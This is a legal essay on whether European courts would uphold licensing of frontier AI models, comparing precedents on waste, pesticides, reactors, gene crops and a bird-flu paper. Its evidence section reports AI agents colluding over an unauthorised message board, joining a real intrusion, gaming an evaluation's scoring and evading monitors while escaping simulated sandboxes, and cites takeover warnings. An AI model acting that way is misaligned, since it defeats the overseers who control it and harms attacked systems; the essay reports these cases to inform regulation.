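Anyone trying to force a European state to license frontier models would start with what the authorities already know. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there have been, where they affected the EU, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has warned that incidents like the one at Hugging Face are likely to recur. Officials from the member states discussed the state of the technology with the Commission on 18 November 2026. After a deadly attack, their governments would find it hard to argue that they had not been warned.

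The state would reply that, unlike the people of Campania, who lived next to burning waste, no applicant lives next to the danger. If everybody faces the same risk, nobody is affected distinctly enough to count as a victim, and in *KlimaSeniorinnen* the court refused to let "virtually anybody" sue. It rejected the four women's own complaints because heat did not affect them severely enough, and heard only the association's. The court justified this exception for the association by the special features of climate change, and in *Cannavacciuolo* it did not extend the exception to the associations that complained about the waste.

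Under present case law, a claim that the state must require licences would probably fail. A claim that it must investigate the risk would have better prospects, because *Cannavacciuolo* suggests that a state with credible warnings of a deadly risk must at least do that. For AI, this would mean testing models or obtaining reliable tests from others. The duty would become more specific if, for example, a security agency reported that criminals were using a particular model against hospitals, a warning similar to the methane report in Istanbul. The state could still choose between a recall, better defences and some other effective response.

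### People who are not yet born

Much of the moral argument about extinction concerns the future people who would never live, but European law gives that argument little support. The Charter's preamble mentions duties towards future generations but gives nobody a right to sue. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights said that the Convention's obligations extend to people alive now and within a state's jurisdiction. Living people can complain about a future violation only in highly exceptional circumstances, with convincing evidence that it is likely to affect them personally.

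The court still took future generations into account. It observed that those who will suffer most from climate change have little say in today's decisions, and counted this as a reason to let associations bring such cases. Similarly, the German Constitutional Court held in its 2021 climate decision that unborn people have no fundamental rights of their own, but that the state has an objective duty to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, whom the constitution expressly mentions.

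The courts in these rulings assumed that future people will exist and inherit a damaged world. If humanity went extinct, those people would never exist, and neither European court has counted that as a loss separate from the deaths of the living. A government would therefore be wise to base its case on the lives of the roughly 450 million people in the EU. It may also count deaths elsewhere as a reason to act, even where the Convention would not oblige it to prevent them.

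### How much must the authorities know?

The leading EU judgment on uncertain risks is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers gave animals small amounts of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. The authorities feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would pass to people, so related medicines would stop working.

The evidence was far from complete. Denmark, which had banned the additive first, conceded that there was no acute threat because its doctors were not yet using those medicines (Segnana 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). The EU's scientific committee thought that the Danish data did not justify a ban. A later experiment on live rats gave new evidence that resistance could spread, though the committee said it added nothing. The Council withdrew the authorisation in December 1998. Pfizer, the world's only producer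 of the additive, challenged the withdrawal in court and lost.

The Court of First Instance, as the General Court was then called, held that the EU need not wait for conclusive proof of a risk or for the harm to occur. But it may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning one that rests on conjecture nobody has scientifically verified. The data available at the time must provide adequate evidence of the risk. The court added that public health takes precedence over economic considerations, even when some companies lose a great deal.

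In the companion case *Alpharma* (reproduced in English by Lexploria), the court said that scientists should assess how probable and how serious the harm would be, and politicians should decide how much risk society should accept. Politicians may take into account whether the harm would be irreversible or delayed. If the data do not allow a full assessment, the authorities may still act, at very short notice if necessary. Judges review these decisions as leniently as in *Fedesa*, but the authorities must examine the evidence carefully and impartially and take independent scientific advice.

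An AI regulator therefore could not refuse a licence merely because the developer had not proved that its model would never cause a disaster. All sides in *Pfizer* agreed that nobody can prove zero risk. The regulator could disagree with its scientific advisers, as the Council did, but Segnana stresses that its reasons would have to match at least the scientific level of theirs. This requirement could matter because the AI Act already gives the Commission a panel of independent experts. Gulotta wants the EU to apply the precautionary principle to AI more widely, and accepts that this might slow innovation.

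### The black hole cases

Courts have already dealt with fears that an experiment would destroy the world. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, accelerates protons and makes them collide. Before it started in September 2008, some people feared that the collisions would create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth.

The fear had some basis in physics. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) explains that the collider might produce such black holes if space has more than three dimensions. Physicists expected them to evaporate at once. CERN's safety reviews of 2003 and 2008 also relied on a simpler argument, that cosmic rays constantly cause more energetic collisions in nature without destroying the Earth. Critics pointed out that black holes made by cosmic rays would fly through the planet, while those made in the collider might stay.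 The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered that certain white dwarfs, which are very dense stars, would trap even the fast ones. Since such stars still exist, the black holes either do not form or do no harm.

Opponents including the German biochemist Otto Rössler asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop the launch. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reports that the court refused shortly before the machine started, but had not yet decided their complaint about the right to life. By February 2010, no court had ruled on the substance, according to Cartlidge. A Swiss case failed because CERN has legal immunity, and one in Hawaii failed because the court lacked jurisdiction.

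A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, went to the German courts. She asked them to make Germany, one of CERN's 20 member states, press for a limit on the collider's energy until somebody had refuted the danger empirically. In the worst case, she said, the Earth had less than five years left. She lost in Cologne and Münster, and on 18 February 2010 the German Constitutional Court declined to hear her complaint, in decision 2 BvR 2502/08.

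The judges agreed with her on several points. They said that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project could cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, that harm must be practically ruled out according to the current state of science and technology. The authorities must take precautions if scientists are discussing a comprehensible way the catastrophe could happen, or at least cannot entirely rule one out.

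She failed because she had not given a coherent account of the danger. Some of her supporting ideas had never been published or even worked out in outline. She expressed a general distrust of physical laws without answering the arguments against her, and she inferred that the experiment was dangerous from the disaster she predicted. The judges held that isolated warnings do not oblige the state to refute them, and that there must be a plausible connection between the experiment and the harm, however large the feared disaster. Otherwise, they reasoned, anybody could stop any research project by inventing a terrible enough warning. They contrasted her case with earlier ones on nuclear power, where nobody doubted that radioactivity kills and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it.

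The woman lost again in October 2012. The higher administrative court in Münster found no objective reason to doubt CERN's safety reports, according to AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012). By then the collider had been running for almost three years.

### What changes when many experts are worried?

Most physicists who had studied the question thought the black hole scenario was impossible, and the minority claimed only that nobody had disproved it. In AI, some of the people raising the alarm helped to build the field. At an event in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said nobody knew how to keep a superintelligent system under control (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a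 three-year alarm bell...*, November 2026). A German court could not dismiss such warnings as isolated.

AI also has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence. Machines more capable than people do not occur in nature, so nobody can point to a long record of harmless results.

The legal positions would also be reversed. The woman in Zurich wanted judges to overrule a government that considered the collider safe. In a licensing case, a developer would ask judges to overrule a government that feared the danger. The judges' respect for official risk assessments, which defeated her, would therefore help the government.

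A developer could still object that expert concern is not the scientific data that *Pfizer* requires. A forecast of takeover depends partly on systems that do not exist yet. Other specialists also expect slower progress. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an explosive improvement that would take AI beyond every human expert before 2029. This disagreement is more about speed than about whether a takeover is possible, but speed affects how close the danger is.

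Judges can assess the credibility of competing forecasts without deciding which is right. The American lawyer Eric Johnson, whose argument Cartlidge describes, wanted courts in such cases to examine how well established the underlying theory is, whether the reviewers are independent, and whether money or group loyalty may have influenced them. He thought this would also work for AI. The physicist Don Lincoln objected that a project's fate might then depend on "a silver tongue". But Johnson's questions are useful for licensing, because AI companies test their own products. A court should put the same questions to experts who warn of disaster, and also ask how the disaster would happen and which of their observations support that account.

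### The evidence in 2026

The evidence on attacks on computer networks now includes a real break-in, at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 had joined the attack. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

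A developer would point out that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. These are fair points about how likely an attack on a real company is to succeed, but they are a weaker argument that the risk is hypothetical. Someone who steals a model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

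The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than a written test because it measured what people could do in practice. But the models dated from mid-2025, and the trial did not show how much a newer model would help a trained biologist. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as reaching the company's lower risk threshold, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

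The main evidence on loss of control is how models behave. METR found that the agents' actions at Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. This resembles Christiano's worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of real helpfulness, so that they learn to game the grading. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. This evidence shows agents working together against restrictions that their developer had set, but it does not show that a model could take power from humanity or would try to.

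### Which dangers pass the threshold?

| Danger | May the EU act on it? | Must a state act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on hospitals, power or water | Yes; tests and a real intrusion support the risk | It probably has to investigate now, and to do more once it knows of a specific threat to life |
| A biological attack with AI help | Probably, because the harm would be so severe, but the novice trial weakens the case | Perhaps investigate; more only with evidence of a specific threat |
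| Agents that escape control and do limited damage | Yes | Only where lives are at real and imminent risk |
| A takeover that ends in human extinction | Uncertain, and closer to yes if the case builds on observed behaviour | Probably not under existing case law |

These answers are inferences from judgments about waste, mudslides and animal feed. The answer on extinction is the most open to dispute. A developer would say that extinction requires a series of steps, including AI abilities far beyond today's models, a lasting goal that conflicts with human survival, and the failure of every human defence. Nobody has observed the whole series, so the developer would call the prediction the kind of conjecture that *Pfizer* excludes, however many people share it.

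The government would answer that the Council had not observed every step in its series either. No Danish patient had died because virginiamycin made a medicine useless, but laboratory evidence supported some of the steps. There is now evidence for some of the steps in the AI case too, as researchers have watched models evade isolation, cooperate without permission and compromise networks. Extinction would also be irreversible, which the authorities may take into account under *Alpharma*.

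A court applying the lenient EU test might accept the government's answer if independent scientists had set out the steps and said which were still guesses. Under the stricter review that applies to privacy or political speech, judges would probably want more. A court would also have difficulty weighing an enormous harm whose probability is disputed.

A careful legislature would therefore base a licence on harms for which it has direct evidence, such as cyberattacks, and mention extinction as a further reason for caution. But this limits what the law may require. Proof that models can break into networks supports testing them for hacking ability and requiring strict security during training. It gives much less support to a lasting ban on every model above a certain size, including models that could pass the test. To justify such a ban, the legislature would have to defend the inference about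 extinction in court.

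## How have European courts judged licences for other dangerous research and technology?

European governments have wanted to restrict other technologies before scientists agreed how dangerous they were. Courts have reviewed an export licence for a paper on bird flu, German rules on genetically modified crops, the permit for an experimental nuclear reactor and EU restrictions on pesticides that harm bees. Governments mostly won, but not always for reasons that apply to AI.

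### The bird flu paper

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, almost always from birds. That September the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The team had altered the virus's genes and then passed it from one ferret's nose to another's until it mutated further. As few as five mutations could be enough for the virus to spread this way, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013).

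An American biosecurity board advised in December 2011 against publishing the crucial details, but reversed its advice three months later. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper outright but had no law that let them. They turned to the EU's 2009 regulation on exports of dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses). The regulation listed dangerous pathogens, including this type of flu virus, and also covered technical information about making them. Fouchier wanted to publish in *Science*, an American journal, so sending the manuscript there counted as an export. Apparently no European state had ever demanded an export licence for a scientific manuscript.

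Fouchier said, "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript" (CIDRAP News, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). But he risked up to six years in prison and eventually applied under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012 (CIDRAP News, *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, 2012), and *Science* published the paper in June.

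Erasmus then went to court to establish that it had never needed a licence. Many scientists saw the requirement as censorship and a threat to academic freedom, according to slides published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021). Erasmus reportedly made a narrower argument in court, claiming the regulation's exemptions for information already in the public domain and for basic research. Newscana's *Don't let fear of bioweapons kill off science* (2013) quotes the definition of basic research as research "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim".

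**Basic research.** Fouchier said he wanted to understand how H5N1 becomes transmissible between mammals. The district court in Haarlem ruled against him on 20 September 2013. The judges held that making the virus airborne was a practical goal, that they had to read exceptions strictly, and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic research.

The first of these reasons is doubtful. A physicist who cools a gas almost to absolute zero also has a practical goal in that sense, but few people would call the experiment applied science. The definition seems to depend on the purpose of the whole project. But Fouchier had weakened his own case. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier sometimes called the work fundamental and at other times described it as a way to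 prevent bird flu or find vaccines. An AI laboratory would have the same difficulty if it told judges that it was exploring how intelligence works and told investors that it was building next year's product.

Erasmus argued that the public-domain exemption applied because the methods for producing the mutant virus were already well known. Newscana agreed, and thought that both exemptions should have applied. But known methods can produce new information, and nobody had published which mutations made H5N1 airborne in ferrets. The exemption also means that a licence can control only the first disclosure, because publication puts the information in the public domain.

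In the summer of 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the Haarlem ruling. The judges said that Erasmus had already received its licence, so it had nothing to gain from the case and the lower court should not have heard it. They did not decide whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. After reading both rulings, Van der Bruggen concluded that the authorities would still expect researchers to apply, and that anyone contesting the requirement should sue before applying or after a refusal.

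The case is therefore a poor precedent for a publication licence, because the only ruling on the substance has no legal force and neither court seems to have weighed the freedom of science or expression against the danger of the paper. The outcome depended mostly on the virus being on a list. This made the rule predictable but left strange gaps. In 2013 another strain, H7N9, infected 135 people in China and killed 43 of them. Fouchier pointed out that he could publish similar experiments on it without a licence because it was not on the list.

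The Dutch academy proposed a permanent commission that could advise scientists from the funding stage onwards. The government rejected this in October 2014 because it thought its own export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office is independent of the government. That lack of independence would also matter to the European Court of Human Rights if it were looking for safeguards against censorship.

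### Could the export rules reach model weights?

Regulation 2021/821 replaced the 2009 rules in September 2021 but kept the list of controlled items and both exemptions. Under Article 2, an export includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU, so a laboratory in Paris that uploads its weights for anyone to download is exporting them. It is less clear whether weights are a controlled item.

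No entry on the regulation's list seems to name model weights. The regulation defines software as a collection of programs, and weights may not qualify because they are numbers that a program uses. It defines technology as the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. A model trained only to design listed pathogens might contain such information, but a general-purpose model that can explain the same thing, along with many unrelated subjects, fits the definition badly. Another entry covers software "specially designed" to create or control tools that defeat a computer's defences. It could apply to a model that a laboratory had fine-tuned to break into computers, but probably not to one that became good at hacking through general training.

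The authorities can also control items that are not on the list. Article 4 lets them require a licence if they tell the exporter that an item may be intended for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This works better for a sale to a suspicious customer than for a public upload, because nobody knows in advance who will use the upload. Article 9 is more promising for a government because it lets a member state add its own controls for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism. The Netherlands used it in 2023 for machines that make advanced chips, and a member state could probably do the same for the weights of models that show dangerous abilities in a stated test.

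In January 2025 the United States introduced a similar measure, an export control on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. Four months later the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Even a well-drafted export control could only partly replace an AI licence. It would not cover training a model in the EU, using it inside the company or selling access to Europeans. It probably would not cover a customer in Brazil who sends questions to a server in Finland, because the weights stay in Finland. It also would not cover weights already online, because those would be in the public domain.

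The research exemption might not help a university much. For listed items it covers technology but not software, so a group that published model weights would first have to show that the weights count as technology. A court that followed the strict approach taken in Haarlem would then ask whether the group had a practical aim, and training a model to perform a task seems to be one.

### Genetically modified crops

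The German law on genetic engineering allowed farmers and scientists to plant modified crops, but under burdensome rules. A public register showed where the crops grew. Anyone handling approved crops commercially, or in a comparable way, had to take precautions against their spread. A grower whose crops' pollen contaminated a neighbour's harvest could owe compensation without having done anything wrong. The government of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt asked the Federal Constitutional Court to strike down these rules as violations of the freedom of research, occupational freedom, property and data protection. Among other things, it feared that vandals would use the register to find the fields.

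The Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010), upheld all of them. It accepted that the risks and benefits of modified crops were in dispute, but treated this uncertainty as a reason for the legislature to be careful rather than to wait. Because science could not yet settle the long-term consequences, lawmakers had "a particular duty of care" under Article 20a of the Basic Law. The 2021 climate decision also relied on that article's duty towards future generations. Legal Planet's *GMOs and German Constitutional Law* (2010) observes that the court seemed to regard modified crops as an unfinished experiment.

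Not all of that reasoning would apply to an AI law, because Article 20a concerns nature and animals. A government would have to rely mainly on the protection of life and health in Article 2(2), except perhaps for a model that might help someone release a crop disease.

The discussion of research is more directly useful. The judges accepted that the burden on scientists was not trivial, because the threat of liability can influence which questions they ask and how they design their experiments. They repeated the court's earlier statement that science serves society best when researchers need not worry about usefulness or political convenience. They recognised that field trials are often a necessary step towards a safe product, and that some studies investigate the spread of the organism itself.

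The judges weighed this against the danger of the experiments themselves. Research on an organism not yet approved may be especially risky, because researchers may not know how it works or what harm it causes, and may be unable to recover it after its release. The legislature could therefore make scientists liable on the same strict terms as commercial growers.

AI developers often say they have to build advanced models to learn how to make them safe. A German court would probably take this seriously as a claim about research, but the government could draw a good answer from the 2010 judgment. If the purpose of an experiment is to find out whether something is dangerous, the experimenters can't yet know that it is safe. This answer works best for a training licence, where neither the developer nor the regulator has seen the finished model.

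The court also rejected the argument that growers needed no further precautions because regulators had already assessed the approved organisms. It reasoned that an approval is a forecast and cannot exclude unforeseen harm. AI developers are likely to make a similar argument about licensed models. By the court's logic, a regulator could still require monitoring and security measures after licensing a model, and the developer could not rely on the licence as proof that these were unnecessary.

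However, the judgment depended partly on how much the law still allowed. The judges stressed that genetic engineering remained generally permitted. Growers did not have to guarantee that nothing would spread, a duty that might have amounted to a ban, and the authorities could demand only what was necessary and reasonable in each case. EU law required permission before releasing a modified organism, and nobody had asked the court to strike that requirement down. The ruling therefore upholds precautions and liability within a licensing system, but supports the licence itself only indirectly.

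Liability also works better for crop damage than for catastrophes. A farmer can compensate a neighbour for a spoiled harvest, but no AI company could pay for the harm caused by a pandemic, and the people with the strongest claims would be dead. A government therefore has a better reason to require permission in advance for AI than the German legislature had for crops.

### The reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972 the German authorities issued a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. Such a reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes, partly as plutonium. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to have the permit revoked, and lost. On appeal, the higher administrative court was so worried about the consequences of plutonium technology that it doubted whether parliament could leave the approval of these reactors to a general licensing law. It referred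 the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

The farmer invoked the right to life to challenge a licence he considered too permissive. An AI developer would instead complain that licensing was too strict, but the judgment remains the most thorough German discussion of what form a licence for a hazardous technology may take.

In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the judges held that the basic decision to allow nuclear power was so important that only parliament could take it. Parliament could, however, leave the safety standard open. The Atomic Energy Act required "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology" without listing the precautions. The judges compared three standards that lawmakers can use:

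- **Generally recognised technical rules** are easy for a court to apply, because it only has to find out what most practitioners think, but they lag behind new developments.
- **The state of the art** keeps up better, since a method can count before everyone has accepted it, but judges and officials find it harder to establish.
- **The current state of science** is the most demanding. According to the full German text, the authority must refuse a licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet provide it.

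The Atomic Energy Act used the last of these. The judges thought rigid rules would have been worse for safety, because a fixed list would become outdated. They accepted some legal uncertainty to allow what they called a dynamic protection of fundamental rights.

This is considerably more permissive than the Court of Justice, which found the criteria in the Greek redundancy law too vague. A government defending "acceptable risk" as a licensing standard would surely cite Kalkar. The comparison is weakened by the fact that nuclear engineers shared an established science of reactors, even though they disagreed about the probability of an accident, while AI has no agreed test of safety. A developer could therefore argue that a standard based on the current state of science refers to something that does not exist. The government could answer that, under the strictest of the three standards, missing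 safety methods are a reason to refuse the licence.

The best-known part of the judgment concerns residual risk. The act did not allow a licence if damage was to be expected, but allowed one even if nobody could exclude future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of damage had to be as low as possible, and the worse the possible consequences, the lower it had to be. In the full German text, the court adds that some uncertainties lie beyond "the threshold of practical reason". According to the court, these come from the limits of human knowledge, nobody can escape them, and all citizens have to bear them as a burden of living in society. Thirty-two years later, the same court used similar reasoning about CERN's particle collider.

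The ruling that citizens must bear the residual risk of a plutonium reactor does not help a developer who has been refused a licence for a language model, because the judges decided only what the state may permit. The full judgment even accepted that the authority could refuse a nuclear licence to an applicant who met every listed condition, if special circumstances made refusal necessary. Residual risk also means the risk that remains after experts have practically ruled a danger out. It would be hard to describe an AI catastrophe that way while prominent researchers, and in some cases the heads of the companies concerned, warn in public that it may well happen.

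Two further points limit the comparison. The judges accepted parliament's lack of detailed knowledge about breeder technology partly because Kalkar was a prototype, meant to prepare for a decision on industrial use in the 1990s at the earliest. A frontier model, by contrast, can reach millions of users within days of its release. The judges also said that new developments might oblige parliament to reconsider its decision, so a licensing law that was constitutional when passed might not remain so.

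Although the farmer lost the case, the reactor never operated. It was complete in 1985, according to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, but could not get an operating licence because the governing party of North Rhine-Westphalia wanted to abandon nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991.

### The pesticides that harmed bees

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds, so that the chemical spreads through the growing plant. The EU had already approved three of them when beekeepers began losing colonies after incidents of misuse. In March 2012 *Science* published two studies suggesting that ordinary doses could threaten honeybee and bumblebee colonies. The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to reassess the insecticides.

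The Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021) that EFSA's January 2013 report found high acute risks to bees from several uses, such as contaminated dust from sowing maize. EFSA also listed many questions it lacked the data to answer, including the long-term risk to the survival of colonies. The member states did not reach a qualified majority for or against a restriction, so the Commission adopted one itself in May 2013. It banned all non-professional use of the three substances and most professional use on around 100 crops, but allowed them in greenhouses and, for some treatments, after flowering.

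The manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta asked the General Court to annul the Commission's restrictions on three neonicotinoid pesticides, and Syngenta also claimed at least €367.9 million in damages. Both companies lost in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018). Bayer appealed, but on 6 May 2021 the Court of Justice confirmed that the precautionary principle justified the restrictions (Agence Europe, *Commission’s decision to restrict use of three bee-killing neonicotinoid pesticides was justified*, 2021).

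The General Court applied the test from *Pfizer*, under which regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk but need not prove that the risk is real. Since the Commission was changing approvals still in force, it had to show that the substances no longer met the criteria. It could do so partly because a 2009 regulation, which began to apply after the substances were approved, had made the criteria stricter. The regulation required that a pesticide cause either negligible exposure of honeybees or no unacceptable effects on their colonies. The court also held that EFSA's assessment was valid even though official guidance on testing for risks to bees was not yet ready.

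Both points would help an AI regulator. A model that passed in 2027 could fail a stricter test in 2029, and the regulator would not have to wait for researchers to perfect the test.

The manufacturers said that milder measures would have been enough, such as better labels, more monitoring, and deflectors on sowing machines to keep dust away from bees. The judges considered each measure. Monitoring collects information about a risk but does not prevent it, and few member states had set up monitoring programmes. EFSA had been unable to measure how well deflectors worked. Labels work only if people read them. Bayer told the court that about 80% of users always or mostly did so, but the survey it submitted put the figure at 66%.

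An AI company would probably offer similar measures: terms of use that forbid hacking, incident reports, and filters that block dangerous answers. The terms of use and incident reports have the same defects as the labels and the monitoring. Filters are more promising because a developer can test them, but the Commission could refuse to rely on them if nobody knew how often they fail against a determined attacker.

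### Bayer's business and property

The General Court dealt with Bayer's fundamental rights in only twelve of more than 600 paragraphs. It said that the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property are not absolute and must be seen in relation to their social purpose. It put environmental protection above economic considerations, as the *Pfizer* judgment had done with public health.

Bayer argued that an approval, once granted, gave it additional property rights, so the Commission should need better reasons to withdraw an approval than to refuse one. The court did not decide whether an approval is property. It held that even if it was, the law protected Bayer sufficiently, because the Commission had to rely on new scientific knowledge and hear the producer first. The restrictions also left the essence of both rights intact, because Bayer could still make pesticides, sell the restricted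 ones for the permitted uses and export them.

After losing the appeal, Bayer complained that the Commission now had "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021). That is an exaggeration, since the Commission must still find that the substance fails the criteria. But the threshold for starting a review is low, so a company that invests billions in a licensed AI model would have to expect one at any time.

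### Comparing the four cases

| Case | What the state did | Main rights or arguments | Evidence of danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouchier (2013, 2015) | Required an export licence for a paper | Exemptions for basic research and public information | A listed virus and experiments on ferrets | Upheld, then annulled on procedural grounds |
| Genetic Engineering Act (2010) | Imposed a register, precautions and strict liability | Research, occupation, property and data protection | Unknown long-term effects, possibly irreversible | Upheld |
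| Kalkar (1978) | Licensed a reactor under an open safety standard | A neighbour's life and health; parliament's duty to decide | A known hazard with an uncertain probability | Licensing law upheld |
| Bayer (2018, 2021) | Restricted pesticides it had approved | Business and property | High acute risks to bees, with gaps in the data | Upheld |

The freedom to conduct a business and the right to property carried the least weight. The German judges showed much more respect for freedom of research in 2010 but still ruled against it, and nobody seems to have tested it in the bird flu case. The right to life probably had the most influence. The farmer at Kalkar could not use it to stop the reactor, but the requirement that the probability of harm be lower when the possible harm is greater comes largely from the duty to protect people like him. In a dispute over an AI licence, that right would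 support the government's case.

These courts required some account of how the harm could happen, but not proof that it would. Other experts could check the evidence for each account. It concerned a virus that infected ferrets, pollen that drifts, a known radioactive material, and a measured dose in nectar. Experts can check the evidence of AI break-ins more easily than forecasts of an AI takeover.

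None of the four challenges permanently stopped a precautionary restriction, but the Commission has lost similar cases. On the day it ruled against Bayer, the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on fipronil, another insecticide, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting or failing to act. In *Artegodan* (2002), the same court annulled the withdrawal of several appetite suppressants. It held that the Commission had no power to withdraw them, and that a change in how doctors judged such drugs did not justify withdrawal without new data about them. On appeal, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment on the first ground alone. In both cases the Commission lost because of how it had reached its decision, and the judges did not decide how much risk society should accept.

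### Do the cases favour AI licensing?

The governments won with both narrow and broad schemes, so narrowness alone doesn't explain their success. The pesticide restrictions were narrow, naming three substances and leaving some uses legal, and so was the list of pathogens applied to Fouchier. But the standard in Kalkar, a duty to take every necessary precaution, was about as broad as a licensing standard can be, and the German rules on crops also left much of the detail to officials and courts.

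The successful schemes all let people continue the activity if they met the conditions, and required officials to justify their demands with scientific knowledge. An AI licence could easily share the first feature. Whether it could share the second depends on how the science of testing models develops, although the bee case suggests that European judges would tolerate quite large gaps in it. On balance, these judgments support licensing for training and release, provided that regulators grant some licences. They offer little guidance on a publication licence, because the one case on that subject ended without a valid ruling on its substance.

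They also give little support to a capability limit. The nearest German precedent is the nuclear phase-out, which parliament accelerated in 2011 after the accident at Fukushima. The Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 6. Dezember 2016* (2016), found the law largely constitutional. It held that parliament could respond to the accident even though it revealed no new danger in German reactors. But it also held that some operators were entitled to compensation or a similar remedy, because they could no longer use all their electricity allowances from an earlier law, or because they had invested while the law promised their plants a longer life. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, although the law had given them up to eleven years to close their plants.

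## Which AI restrictions would the rights outweigh?

The German Constitutional Court upheld the rules on genetically modified crops, and the General Court upheld the restrictions on pesticides. In both cases, the judges weighed burdens against dangers without explaining exactly how. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has tried to express this weighing as a formula. No European court is likely to decide an AI case with it, but it helps identify which assumption a result depends on.

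### The weight formula

Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, starts from a rule he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. He then multiplies three factors for the right, does the same for the aim, and divides the first product by the second:

**Result = (I × W × R for the right) ÷ (I × W × R for the aim)**

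- **I is intensity.** For the right, it grades how severely the measure restricts it. For the aim, it grades how much the aim would suffer if the state did not act. A light effect counts as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4.
- **W is abstract weight**, the importance of a right or aim before anyone looks at the facts, also 1, 2 or 4. Life, for example, has more of it than the general freedom to do as one likes. García-Yzaguirre, in *Abstract Weight Revisited*, describes it as a "defeasible priority", one that other considerations can still defeat.
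- **R is the reliability of the factual premises.** It is 1 if they are reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible, and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false.

Above 1 the right prevails, and below 1 the aim does. At exactly 1 the legislature may choose.

The German Constitutional Court thought that requiring tobacco companies to print health warnings restricted their occupational freedom only slightly, and that the health risks of smoking were great. If the abstract weights are equal and the facts reliable, the result is 1/4, so the requirement is easily lawful. Alexy would count a total ban on tobacco as a serious restriction. The result would then be 1, and parliament could choose whether to impose the ban.

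Courts do not calculate this way. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* disputes that Alexy's theory is representative even of the German proportionality test. Alexy himself treats the numbers as an illustration, because the real premises are "not numbers but judgments" about burdens, importance and evidence.

The formula can still reveal a court's unstated judgment. In 1994 the German Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis although it found the legislature's factual assumptions no better than plausible. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the aim therefore weighed only 4 × 1/2 = 2, leaving out the equal abstract weights. The ban could then be lawful only if it restricted liberty moderately at most, and this is where people who consider a criminal penalty a serious restriction disagree with the court.

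### A training licence and a capability limit

The grades in this example are illustrative. Preventing a catastrophe gets I = 4 because many people would die if the state did nothing. It gets W = 4 because life ranks first among the interests that European courts protect. The aim is therefore worth 4 if the claim of danger is merely not evidently false, 8 if it is plausible and 16 if the evidence for it is reliable.

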